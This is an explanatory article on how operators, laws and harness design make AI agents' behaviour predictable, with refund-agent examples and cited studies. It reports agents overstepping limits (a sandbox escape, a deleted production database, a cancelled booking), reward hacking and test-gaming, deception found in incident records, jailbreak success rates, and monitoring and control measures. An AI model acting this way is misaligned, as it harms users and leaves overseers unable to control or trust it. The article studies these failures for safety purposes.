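# Human-side constraints for predictable AI behaviour: proposals, arguments and objections

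## What human-side constraints are and what predictable behaviour means

A human-side constraint is a limit that people put on the use or surroundings of an artificial intelligence (AI) model without changing the model itself. Examples include a spending cap on an automated purchasing system, a rule that an employee must approve each purchase, and a law that makes the company pay for mistakes. The other way to get an AI system to behave as intended is to change the model through training, which is the approach most research on the problem takes. A company can use both. The constraints matter more now that language models take actions as well as answer questions, because an error by a system with access to files and bank accounts can cause a lost database or a wrong payment, not just a bad sentence.

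### The parts of a deployed system

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its weights) that turns an input text into probabilities for the text that follows. It cannot look up an order or send money without a harness, the software that wraps the model and carries out its actions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as determining what information the model receives, which tools it may call, when checks run and when the work stops. A tool is a function such as a database search or a bank transfer. Model, harness and tools together make an agent, which runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt, the model's output names an action, and the harness performs it and feeds back the result.

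Some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble beforehand and "harness" for the software that runs it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because the running software keeps rebuilding the scaffold. It also reviews evidence that changing this layer changes what the same model can do. In one example from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public page of test results, an agent failed every task with an Excel file because its harness lacked one software import.

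Three parties are involved with the agent. The provider trains the model or puts it on the market, the operator deploys the system, and the user gives it tasks or receives its output.

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles 1,000 refund requests a day. The shop is the operator, its customers are the users, and the company that sells access to the model is the provider. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks that the customer placed it, applies the refund policy, works out the amount, issues the payment and writes a reply. The agent's behaviour here means what happens to the money, which is separate from what the reply says. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws the same distinction in its engineering guidance, where a flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists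 in the database.

### Changing the model or changing its surroundings

Training-based alignment adjusts a model's weights to make preferred outputs more probable. The provider starts with a network that has learned to continue text, then trains it on examples of good answers or on ratings of its own answers. The main advantage is that the change carries over to every product that uses the model. But it is a change in tendencies, spread over billions of numbers, so nobody can inspect the model and find an explicit rule such as "never refund the same order twice".

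The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a well-known version of this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Danaher (2014) summarises the two classes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*. Capability control limits what an AI can do, whatever its motivations, and motivation selection tries to give it harmless or benevolent ones. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the same chapter, lists the forms of capability control, including boxing (cutting contact with the outside world), stunting (restricting abilities or information), tripwires that shut the system down when it crosses some boundary, and incentives to cooperate. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, has since restated the pair as control over an AI's motivations and control over its options.

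Bostrom told Popular Science, in *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us*, that the limits could be useful early on, but that a superintelligence might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out. Containment has already failed in practice. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment, exploited an unknown flaw in a package-installation service and reached the public internet.

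Human-side constraints partly overlap with capability control. A written instruction doesn't change the model's weights, but it works by influencing what the model does, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Bostrom's classes. Legal duties fall outside both classes because they bind people. They fit better with what Bostrom called the first principal-agent problem, the long-standing difficulty of getting an employee or contractor to do what the sponsor wants.

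### What "predictable" means

Predictability is the probability that a system's behaviour falls within a range that someone has specified in advance, under stated conditions of use. In symbols it is

$$P(B \in A \mid C),$$

where $B$ is the behaviour, $A$ the set of acceptable behaviours and $C$ the conditions. For the refund agent, $A$ might contain three things: paying the amount the policy allows to the customer who placed the order, refusing when the policy says so, and passing the request to an employee. $C$ would cover the current model and harness, the current policy, and requests that arrive through the shop's own chat window.

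How informative the probability is depends entirely on $A$ and $C$. If the shop defines $A$ after the fact to fit whatever the agent did, or so broadly that any payment counts, the probability is 100% but useless.

The definition is close to an older one from engineering, where reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a given period under given operating conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that this definition transfers directly to AI agents. It requires an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and bounded operating conditions, and they argue that agents currently lack all three. An agent can reach a correct result by an unsafe path. It may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed at design time, and the software and data around it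 keep changing.

That seems right for a general-purpose assistant, but only partly right for the refund agent. The shop can define a wrong payment, has records of the requests customers send, and can limit the agent to handling them. So a constraint on use may raise the probability of acceptable behaviour, and it also makes that probability possible to estimate. The estimate stays rough because customers can type anything and providers update their models.

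Predictability is different from accuracy. An agent that settles 600 of the 1,000 requests correctly and hands the other 400 to employees completes only 60% of the work, but it stays inside $A$ every time. A second agent that settles 950 correctly and pays the wrong amount on 50 completes more of the work but is less predictable. The pattern of errors also matters. If the agent always gets orders with discount codes wrong, the shop can route those orders elsewhere, but if it errs on a random 5%, the shop can't tell which orders to route.

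Predictable behaviour is not necessarily safe either. If the shop's policy allows a refund to anyone who quotes an order number, an agent that follows it perfectly will give refunds to thieves. The fault lies in the range that the shop chose. Conversely, an erratic agent with no payment tool is unpredictable but fairly harmless. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent can score well on their measures while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user intended.

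Producing identical output for identical input is a third property, and language models do not reliably have it. Even at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice, results vary with rounding in the arithmetic and with how many other requests the server is processing. This variation need not matter to the shop, because two differently worded letters that announce the same correct refund both lie inside $A$. A wrong refund lies outside $A$ even if the model issues the same one five times in a row.

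### How researchers measure it

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 problems that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations, and the team used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that earlier researchers had found free of errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

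Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that correctly approves a refund in three runs out of five gets 0.04, four out of five gives 0.36, and five out of five gives 1. Zero out of five also gives 1, so an agent can be consistent while always being wrong. The least accurate of the 15 agents in Princeton's tracker comes close to this. It is right on 16.7% of tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, in a group whose scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

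The paper uses "predictability" for a narrower property than the one defined above, which is whether people can use an agent's stated confidence to judge when to trust it. This depends on calibration, meaning that tasks marked 80% confident succeed 80% of the time, and discrimination, meaning that successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that reports 70% for everything and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence can't help a shop decide which refunds to check by hand. The paper's summary measure, the Brier score, is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. The top-ranked agent in the tracker scores 0.84 with an accuracy of 74.6%. A flat confidence of 74.6% on every task would have scored about 0.81, so the agent's own confidence estimates added only a little.

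Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and for some of the most recent models it got worse. Most agents handled broken tools well, but several still had trouble when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than earlier ones. The most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

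These results deserve some caution. The team used one harness per set of tasks and notes that others could give different results, which is an awkward limitation because the harness matters so much. Another AI model judged the rule violations. The newest systems in the sample, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from mid-2026 at the latest. The methods are also still changing. According to the tracker, an earlier version of the consistency formula gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, propose different statistics for the same purpose, comparing both the outputs and the sequences of actions when a request is reworded without changing its meaning.

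### Why small error rates matter

An agent works in many steps, and the chance of at least one error grows with each step. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds at every step about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
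| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The refund agent takes about seven steps per request. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 93.2% of requests go through without an error, and about 68 a day have at least one error. To reduce that to one a day, each step would have to succeed about 99.986% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption, and real agents surely violate it. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless run can be anywhere from zero, if every run contains exactly one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. A good harness may also catch a mistake and retry. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long runs as an open research question, so the 37% is an illustration of scale, not a forecast for any particular system.

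Clustering also matters across requests. The same 1% error rate could mean ten wrong refunds every day, or none for 99 days and then 1,000 on the next, for example because the agent misread a new clause in the policy. The shop could absorb the first as a running cost, but for the second it needs a way to stop the payments.

### Five places for a constraint

Lu and Bengio make humans responsible for defining an agent's goals, the limits of its authority, the harms it must not cause and the decisions that need a person's approval. People can write these choices into a deployed system, or impose them on it, at five places.

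1. Instructions. The operator tells the model, in ordinary language, what the refund policy is and what to do in doubtful cases. This shifts the probabilities of what the model does, sometimes a great deal, but the model has to comply. The coding company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it, an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite.
2. Enforced limits. Ordinary software blocks certain actions whether or not the model cooperates. If the payment system accepts one refund per request and none above $200, then 1,000 requests cannot cost the shop more than $200,000 in a day, however badly the agent behaves. The amounts below the cap may all be wrong. When such a check is missing, an agent may find the gap: Lu and Bengio describe one that, when its user asked about moving up a gym-class waitlist, cancelled a stranger's place because the booking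 software never checked who was asking.
3. Human approval. An employee must accept a payment before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with a 90% success rate can be a useful assistant under review and an unacceptable system without it. That depends on the reviewer noticing the other 10%.
4. Access. The operator or provider decides who may use the system and for what. The shop might open the agent only to logged-in customers with a recent order. In the formula, this changes $C$: the agent faces fewer kinds of request, and fewer people with a reason to deceive it.
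5. Legal duties. Legislators and courts settle what operators and providers must do beforehand and who pays afterwards. A liability rule does nothing inside a single refund. It gives the shop a reason to set the cap, pay the reviewer and keep the records, and it may give the customer her money back.

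## Arguments that safety depends on the setting as well as the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that no provider can train a model to be safe from misuse in every setting. If providers could make models safe everywhere, all five kinds of constraint would be little more than a backup. *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) criticises people in the field for assuming that safety can be built into the model, and for rarely stating that assumption. Companies pay testers to attack a model before its release, researchers try to fix refusals that attackers keep getting around, and policymakers look for the amount of training computation at which a model becomes dangerous enough to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect limited results from these efforts, because most safety questions can't be answered without knowing who is using the model and for what.

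### The phishing argument

They argue that whether an output does harm or good depends on what people do with it. The model receives only the request and whatever else the user chooses to supply, and a user with bad intentions will leave out anything incriminating. When a harmful and a harmless request arrive in the same words, training can only make the model refuse both or answer both. Distinguishing them requires information the model doesn't have, so they conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

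The main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening infected files. Such an email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to click a link. In their own small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models write persuasive emails of this kind, using public information to tailor them to one person. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the fraudster never shows it to the model. A model that refused to write the email would also have to refuse a project manager with a real deadline.

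Their argument is verbal, but a little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of the people who send a particular request mean harm, that refusing one of them prevents harm worth $H$ on average, and that refusing an honest user destroys value $B$. Refusing everyone who sends the request pays only if

$$qH > (1-q)B, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

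Suppose, using invented figures, that an honest email is worth 1 dollar and the average phishing email does 50 dollars of damage, since most fail. Refusing is then better if more than about 2% of the requests come from fraudsters. If the share is one in a thousand, the model should write the email. Better training changes how the model responds, but it does not change the share of fraudsters, $q$, and only more information about the sender can distinguish them from other users. The harm from writing the email, $H$, is also smaller if the fraudster can write it himself or get it from another model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want risk assessments to count only the harm that a model adds to what people can already do.

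Their disinformation example has the same structure. Someone could ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading framing afterwards, so a model that never wrote a false sentence would still be useful for disinformation. They cite research finding that true but misleading social media posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false posts did.

The biological-weapons example is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the information is already on the internet, that the hard part is the laboratory work, and that most questions about this work concern synthetic biology in general. Even if all of this is true, refusal could still make sense because the harm prevented, $H$, is enormous. If $H$ is a million times the value of answering a legitimate request, refusal is the better choice once more than about one request in a million comes from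 a would-be attacker. A provider can therefore accept the argument from context and still refuse some legitimate biologists.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant a few exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally listed sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the person consented. They still think a blanket refusal to produce nudes is sensible, since the public loses much less by it than by a refusal to write emails. Their position is therefore milder than the title, because it depends on how much a refusal hurts honest users, which differs from one kind of request to another.

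Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences that act where an attack arrives. Email scanners and lists of known malicious addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, and their makers have had a couple of decades to improve them. A provider that runs the model on its own computers can also review a suspicious account's past activity. This is much easier than judging a single request, because the investigator may have hundreds of queries to examine and sometimes an actual attack that used the model's output. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had little evidence of how well such monitoring worked, because providers published almost nothing about it.

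The argument covers misuse, including misuse that looks harmless, such as homework. Narayanan and Kapoor think it also applies to accidents, but less strongly. That reservation matters for a case like the refund agent, which usually has the order, the policy and the customer's message when it pays the wrong amount. Missing context therefore explains few of those errors, and a better model might well avoid them.

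### What training does prevent

In an earlier essay, *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, Narayanan, Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar give training more credit, arguing that it made chatbots fit to sell. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but a prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a" brought out offensive stereotypes. Training on human ratings largely solved this. A couple of weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta released its Galactica model and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. People now have to make a deliberate effort to get such text from a chatbot.

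How well refusal training stops people who try to misuse a model depends on their resources. A government can train its own model. A scammer with a small budget can pay someone to retrain an open model until the refusals disappear. A teenager who wants to harass a classmate uses the product as it comes, so refusals help, as do any other safeguards the company has built around the model. Narayanan and Kapoor repeated this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they credit alignment with reducing harmful and biased outputs and slowing down casual attackers.

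Results from public competitions fit this picture fairly well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests that the security startup opened in December 2026, includes a contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, trying to get past their safeguards. About 2.8% of the attempts worked. Roughly three quarters of the participants never succeeded, which makes them resemble the casual attacker, but the other 1,179 succeeded more than 157,000 times in total.

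A low success rate per attempt is also a poor guide to the risk from someone who can keep trying. In Gray Swan's separate test of requests for help with biological weapons, a single attempt has a 2.9% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, there would be a 77% chance that at least one of 50 would succeed. They aren't independent, and a provider may close the account long before the fiftieth, which is another defence outside the model.

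### Between trusting the model and approving every step

The 2025 essay extends the argument from misuse to accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor treat alignment and human approval of every action as two extremes. Alignment leaves safety decisions to the AI system, while full approval has a person second-guess all of them. They expect full approval to fail in most businesses, because either the reviewer will start approving actions without checking them, or a competitor with a faster and less safe process will win the customers.

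Much of what they recommend instead comes from the engineering of other hazardous systems. Auditors check before launch, and at intervals afterwards, whether the system does what its owner claims. At the refund shop, an employee might rework 500 settled requests every quarter. Staff also monitor the live system, with alerts for unusual activity such as a doubling of refunds on one product. A fail-safe puts the system into a harmless state when something breaks. For example, the agent could pass requests to staff if the order database stops responding. A circuit breaker halts operations when some quantity crosses a preset limit. Stock exchanges adopted new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in prices to which automated trading probably contributed. Designers can also make actions reversible, for instance by holding each refund for a day before sending the money.

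These controls take less of people's time than full approval because people step in only when something looks wrong. Their weakness is that somebody has to define "wrong" in advance. An agent that overpays every customer by 4% would probably never trip a circuit breaker, and the shop wouldn't discover the error until the audit.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring would catch many incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if people had applied it. An agent that did erase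 the evidence would be less likely to appear in the collection, so the finding is reassuring mainly about the systems and failures that METR could see.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect these methods to keep working for advanced AI, partly because they doubt that AI will greatly outperform people with AI tools. This doubt is the most disputed part of their case.

### Upstream, downstream and the older industries

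Safety engineers also emphasised the setting long before language models existed. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call their tradition "downstream" because it assesses a product where people use it. The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in different places. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply and take special care over the control software. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance workers, and the best safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near.

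A downstream analysis begins with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump set to the wrong dose. Engineers work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forwards from known faults in each part to their effects on the whole system. Then they add controls until no single fault can cause the hazard. For the refund shop, the hazard might be a payment to the wrong person. The causes could include a misread message, a stolen order number or a database that returns the wrong record, and only the misreading would be a fault in the model.

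"Upstream" safety is the work that AI companies do on general models, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. McDermid and colleagues find this work useful but hard to interpret without knowing the setting in which the model will be used. Traditional engineering may aim for less than one dangerous failure in a million operations, while tests of some models have shown attackers getting past the safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. How serious that failure rate is depends on what a successful attack leads to. Car engineers have a procedure for certifying a component before anyone knows where it will be used. One of McDermid's group advised on such a case, an electric motor that could drive each wheel separately or a whole axle. He found it harder than analysing an actual design because he had to work through every possible arrangement.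 A general-purpose model can be used in far more arrangements than a motor.

The engineers propose joining the two kinds of work in one safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The provider would supply evidence about the general model, and the operator would connect it to the hazards of its own system. A provider might report, for example, that a model becomes less accurate when conditions differ from its training data. A company taking a self-driving car from France to Germany would then have to ask which road signs differ and whether the car can still read them in time. Turning a provider's broad findings into specific hazards is still a research problem. The engineers also warn against using one model to check another if both learned from the same data, since both may fail on the same case.

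Other industries support a related claim, that operators need their own safety staff. Airlines have to run safety-management programmes throughout the life of a fleet, even though manufacturers build the aircraft. Hospitals report medical-device problems that never appeared in the maker's trials. In both cases the product is used in conditions that its maker couldn't observe. By this reasoning, a bank that runs a loan-processing agent needs people who can test, monitor and stop it, however careful the provider has been.

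Banking offers an example of how to divide this work between a model's vendor and its user. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use, for example to price loans. It told banks to validate their own use of the models they buy, and to obtain evidence from the vendor about how the product was designed and tested.

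McDermid and colleagues describe the wider pattern similarly. Developers do much of the safety analysis because they can see the design, and independent reviewers scrutinise it more closely as the potential harm increases. Airlines and hospitals add their own safety work to a product whose design somebody has already analysed in detail. Nobody can yet analyse a network with billions of weights in that way. The comparison with older industries therefore supports having safety staff at the operator, but not the idea that they could make up for a poorly understood model.

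A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why both the model and the setting matter. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the tool, made by the health-software company Epic, looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in the test data often meant that the doctor had already recognised sepsis. Hospital use revealed the failure, but more vigilance by staff would not have made the predictions good, because the mistake was in the model.

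### Tracing a failure back to people

If a failure can start with the provider, the operator or the user, blaming "the AI" overlooks most of the possible causes. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) makes this criticism of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, in which a company sets capability thresholds for its models and promises safeguards once a model crosses one. These frameworks and the laws based on them treat failure as the result of a model evading control or pursuing its own goals. Singhal responds that the model's judgement comes from the people who wrote its training data, ranked its answers and wrote the principles the company trains it to follow. Other people set the thresholds that determine which safeguards apply to it.

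The idea comes from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction to slow down that keeps working after the engineer has left. Singhal sees a trained model the same way, as a means for absent people to keep acting. On this view, a model that "goes rogue" has overstepped a limit set by people who had not thought of that case. The title refers to the mistake of thinking a system is safe because someone has put a conscience into its most visible part.

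Singhal also separates safety from security. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. Security means enforcing a policy that a system's owner has written. By these definitions, the company frameworks mostly concern security, because the developer picks the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards suffice. A model can stay within every limit the developer sets while the people who use it do harm. Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did.

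This is persuasive as an account of responsibility, but it helps much less with prediction. Singhal concedes that training transforms the judgements that go into it and can produce behaviour that no contributor expected, and cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a narrow set of insecure code. The model went on to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A list of everyone who contributed to that training would have helped an investigator afterwards, but it wouldn't have let anyone forecast the result, which had to be found by testing the model. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and leaves open how well they work.

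### What belongs in the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, while others belong in the system or the place of use. Choosing between them takes skill, and he finds blanket statements against either unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay allowed exceptions and denied that alignment was useless, so the disagreement is partly about how much those exceptions cover.

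The cases that call for safeguards in training probably cover more than two categories of content. Training is a good place for a safeguard when an output is harmful in nearly every setting, when refusing barely inconveniences honest users, or when a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, since reviewing logs afterwards can't undo an epidemic. A provider that corrects a model also protects every operator that uses it, including those with no safety staff, while a check added by one shop protects only that shop. But mistakes in training can spread just as widely. Singhal points out that a skewed instruction to the people who rate answers affects every deployment at once unless a later safeguard catches it.

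Training can't give a model facts that only the operator has. For example, a shop may have changed its returns policy this morning, or a customer's account may have been taken over last night. The shop has to supply those facts to the agent or act on them itself.

### Does an agent's wider view weaken the argument?

The phishing argument depends on the model answering one request at a time. An agent receives much more, including files, search results, the output of its tools and the record of what it has done so far. If a fraudster asks an agent to do the whole job of finding employees' profiles, writing to them, collecting the passwords they enter and logging in, the steps together are evidence of fraud, and his request no longer looks like the project manager's. In the formula, $q$ is close to 1 for that sequence of steps, so the model can refuse without inconveniencing honest users.

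The fraudster's obvious response is to break the job up, so that one session looks for profiles, another writes the email, and a program on his own computer joins the pieces. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this arrangement when they write that the harm lies in how the attacker combines innocent tasks, and that this information exists only in the attacker's own code. The extra work might stop an amateur, since he now has to build software to do what the agent would have done for him. The fraudster can also supply false context, such as claiming that the attack is a security test the company has ordered, because a real test can involve the same steps. As Singhal observes, a model cannot independently establish a user's intent beyond what the user types.

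A model could judge intentions better if it had extensive access to the user's personal information, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a poor trade-off. It violates the principle of least privilege, by which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires, and it lets attackers steal private data through the model. A provider can gather some of the same context without showing it to the model by examining all of an account's sessions together. This stops a fraudster who splits the job within one account, but not one who spreads it over several providers or uses an open model on his own machine, because no provider then sees the whole job.

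Wider context mostly helps the refund agent, because the shop already holds that information. Forty refund requests under different names, all for payment to the same bank card, look suspicious only when seen together. An ordinary database query would also find them, at lower cost and with the same result every time.

Agents therefore weaken the phishing argument, but mainly where the person misusing them makes little effort. They can also fail in a way that the argument didn't address. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, in the incident Lu and Bengio describe, no user had hidden a purpose from them. Narayanan and colleagues expected alignment to matter more as AI systems gained autonomy, although they were already very doubtful about relying on it as the main defence for a model with access to personal data.

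### Changing the model, then changing the setting

Researchers can partly measure how much the model itself matters by putting different models in the same setting and comparing their behaviour. Gray Swan did this for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task through a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

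Gray Swan has published results of this test for 20 models. These five show the range:

| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. Models from the same company also differ a great deal, so knowing the provider is not enough. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that successive Claude models behaved very differently in the same test environment.

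This is strong evidence against the view that the choice of model hardly matters once the surroundings are right. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument concerns misuse. In the storage scenario, the agent could have found out that the file was in use, or asked. An operator would also want to know how the cheating is spread across scenarios, because an average rate of 0.8% could mean a little cheating everywhere, or cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and none in the other 24. Detection is another source of error. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

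*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that kept the models the same and changed the setting, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with an automatic check that they could pass without doing the work properly, and they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

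These differences are about as large as those between models, and they came from changing what the agents could read. They lend some support to the view, stronger than Narayanan and Kapoor's, that only a whole system can be aligned or misaligned. On this view, a model merely has tendencies that its harness and instructions bring out or suppress. The view appeals to people outside the big AI companies because anyone who can program can work on a harness. But Gray Swan's results show that models' tendencies differ greatly, so an operator learns a lot from comparing models before building anything around them.

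The effects of the model and the setting depend on each other, so good behaviour can't be divided into a share from each. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that instructions against cheating reduced it overall but increased it in a few models. A shop that has tested its refund agent with one model therefore has to test it again after switching to another, even if the new model scores better on a public tracker.

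Vaid found that most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected, and that 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The cheating also carried over to new work. On a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Operators that run several agents on a shared log should therefore probably remove rejected cheats from it, since labelling them as rejected offers little protection.

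## Written instructions and disciplined use

Instructions are the easiest constraint for an operator to use, because anyone who can write can change them and the change takes effect with the next request. In experiments on cheating, Vaid found that agents' behaviour depends heavily on the text they receive, so it is reasonable to hope that well-chosen text will keep it stable. Other proposals focus on users, who could learn to ask safer questions and notice bad answers.

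### How an instruction changes the probabilities

A language model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. For an instruction $x$, a customer's message $m$ and an output $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y \mid x, m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, m, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

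The instruction appears in every factor of the formula, so it can influence the whole output. But it is only text, like the customer's message and the tool results, and the formula gives it no extra weight. A model that puts the shop's policy above a customer's demand to ignore it does so because the provider trained it to.

Suppose a customer wants a refund on a coat 33 days after delivery, and the shop allows 30. The shop's AI agent should either refuse or pass the request to an employee. The shop runs three websites and gives the agent a separate instruction on each. The probabilities below are invented.

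| Instruction | Share of requests | Pays | Refuses | Passes on | Acceptable | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund within 30 days and refuse later requests | 80% | 2% | 96% | 2% | 98% | 0.28 bits |
| Follow the policy, but be generous to loyal customers | 10% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 60% | 1.56 bits |
| Refund within 300 days (a typing error) | 10% | 98% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.16 bits |
| All three websites together | 100% | 15.4% | 80.4% | 4.2% | 84.6% | 0.86 bits |

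Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible actions:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y).$$

The entropy is zero when one action is certain and about 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely. Knowing the instruction cannot raise the entropy on average, or $H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y)$, which is a theorem of information theory. Here the weighted average over the three websites is 0.40 bits, compared with 0.86 bits for someone who doesn't know which website received the request.

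The theorem only covers the average, so it doesn't show that adding an instruction always makes a model more predictable. The "generous" instruction has an entropy of 1.56 bits, well above 0.86, because it gives the agent one reason to pay and another to refuse. The theorem also compares knowing the instruction with not knowing it, rather than having an instruction with having none. A model without instructions has its own distribution, which a new instruction may narrow or widen.

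The instruction with the typing error produces the lowest entropy and the worst result, because the agent pays almost every time. A shop that tested only for consistency would choose this instruction over the other two.

### Rules that users have devised

Programmers who work with coding agents have devised their own ways to make the agents follow instructions. *Human Spec*, a programmer's blog post, describes one for Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet, which tended to do more than the author wanted. In one case, a test failed because some code passed a function the wrong kind of matrix. Claude changed the function to accept that kind of matrix instead of fixing the faulty code, although such a matrix would have exhausted the computer's memory on any real problem.

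The author now writes requirements into the program's files as comments labelled "HUMAN spec". A standing instruction forbids the agent to edit these comments and requires it to make the code fit them. The agent may suggest changes to a requirement, but only the user can adopt them. Because each requirement is in the file it governs, the agent finds it again in the next session. The author was happy with the results after a short trial but did not measure them.

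A more ambitious idea is to put a fixed set of general principles in the system prompt, the operator's text that the harness places before every conversation. For the refund agent, one principle might be to treat customers in the same position alike. Supporters expect such principles to keep the model's interpretation steady when a user rewords a request or argues at length, but this is untested. A fair test would send the same reworded requests to an agent with the principles, one with an ordinary policy of equal length, and one with neither. The ordinary policy would help show whether any improvement came from the principles or simply from having more instructions.

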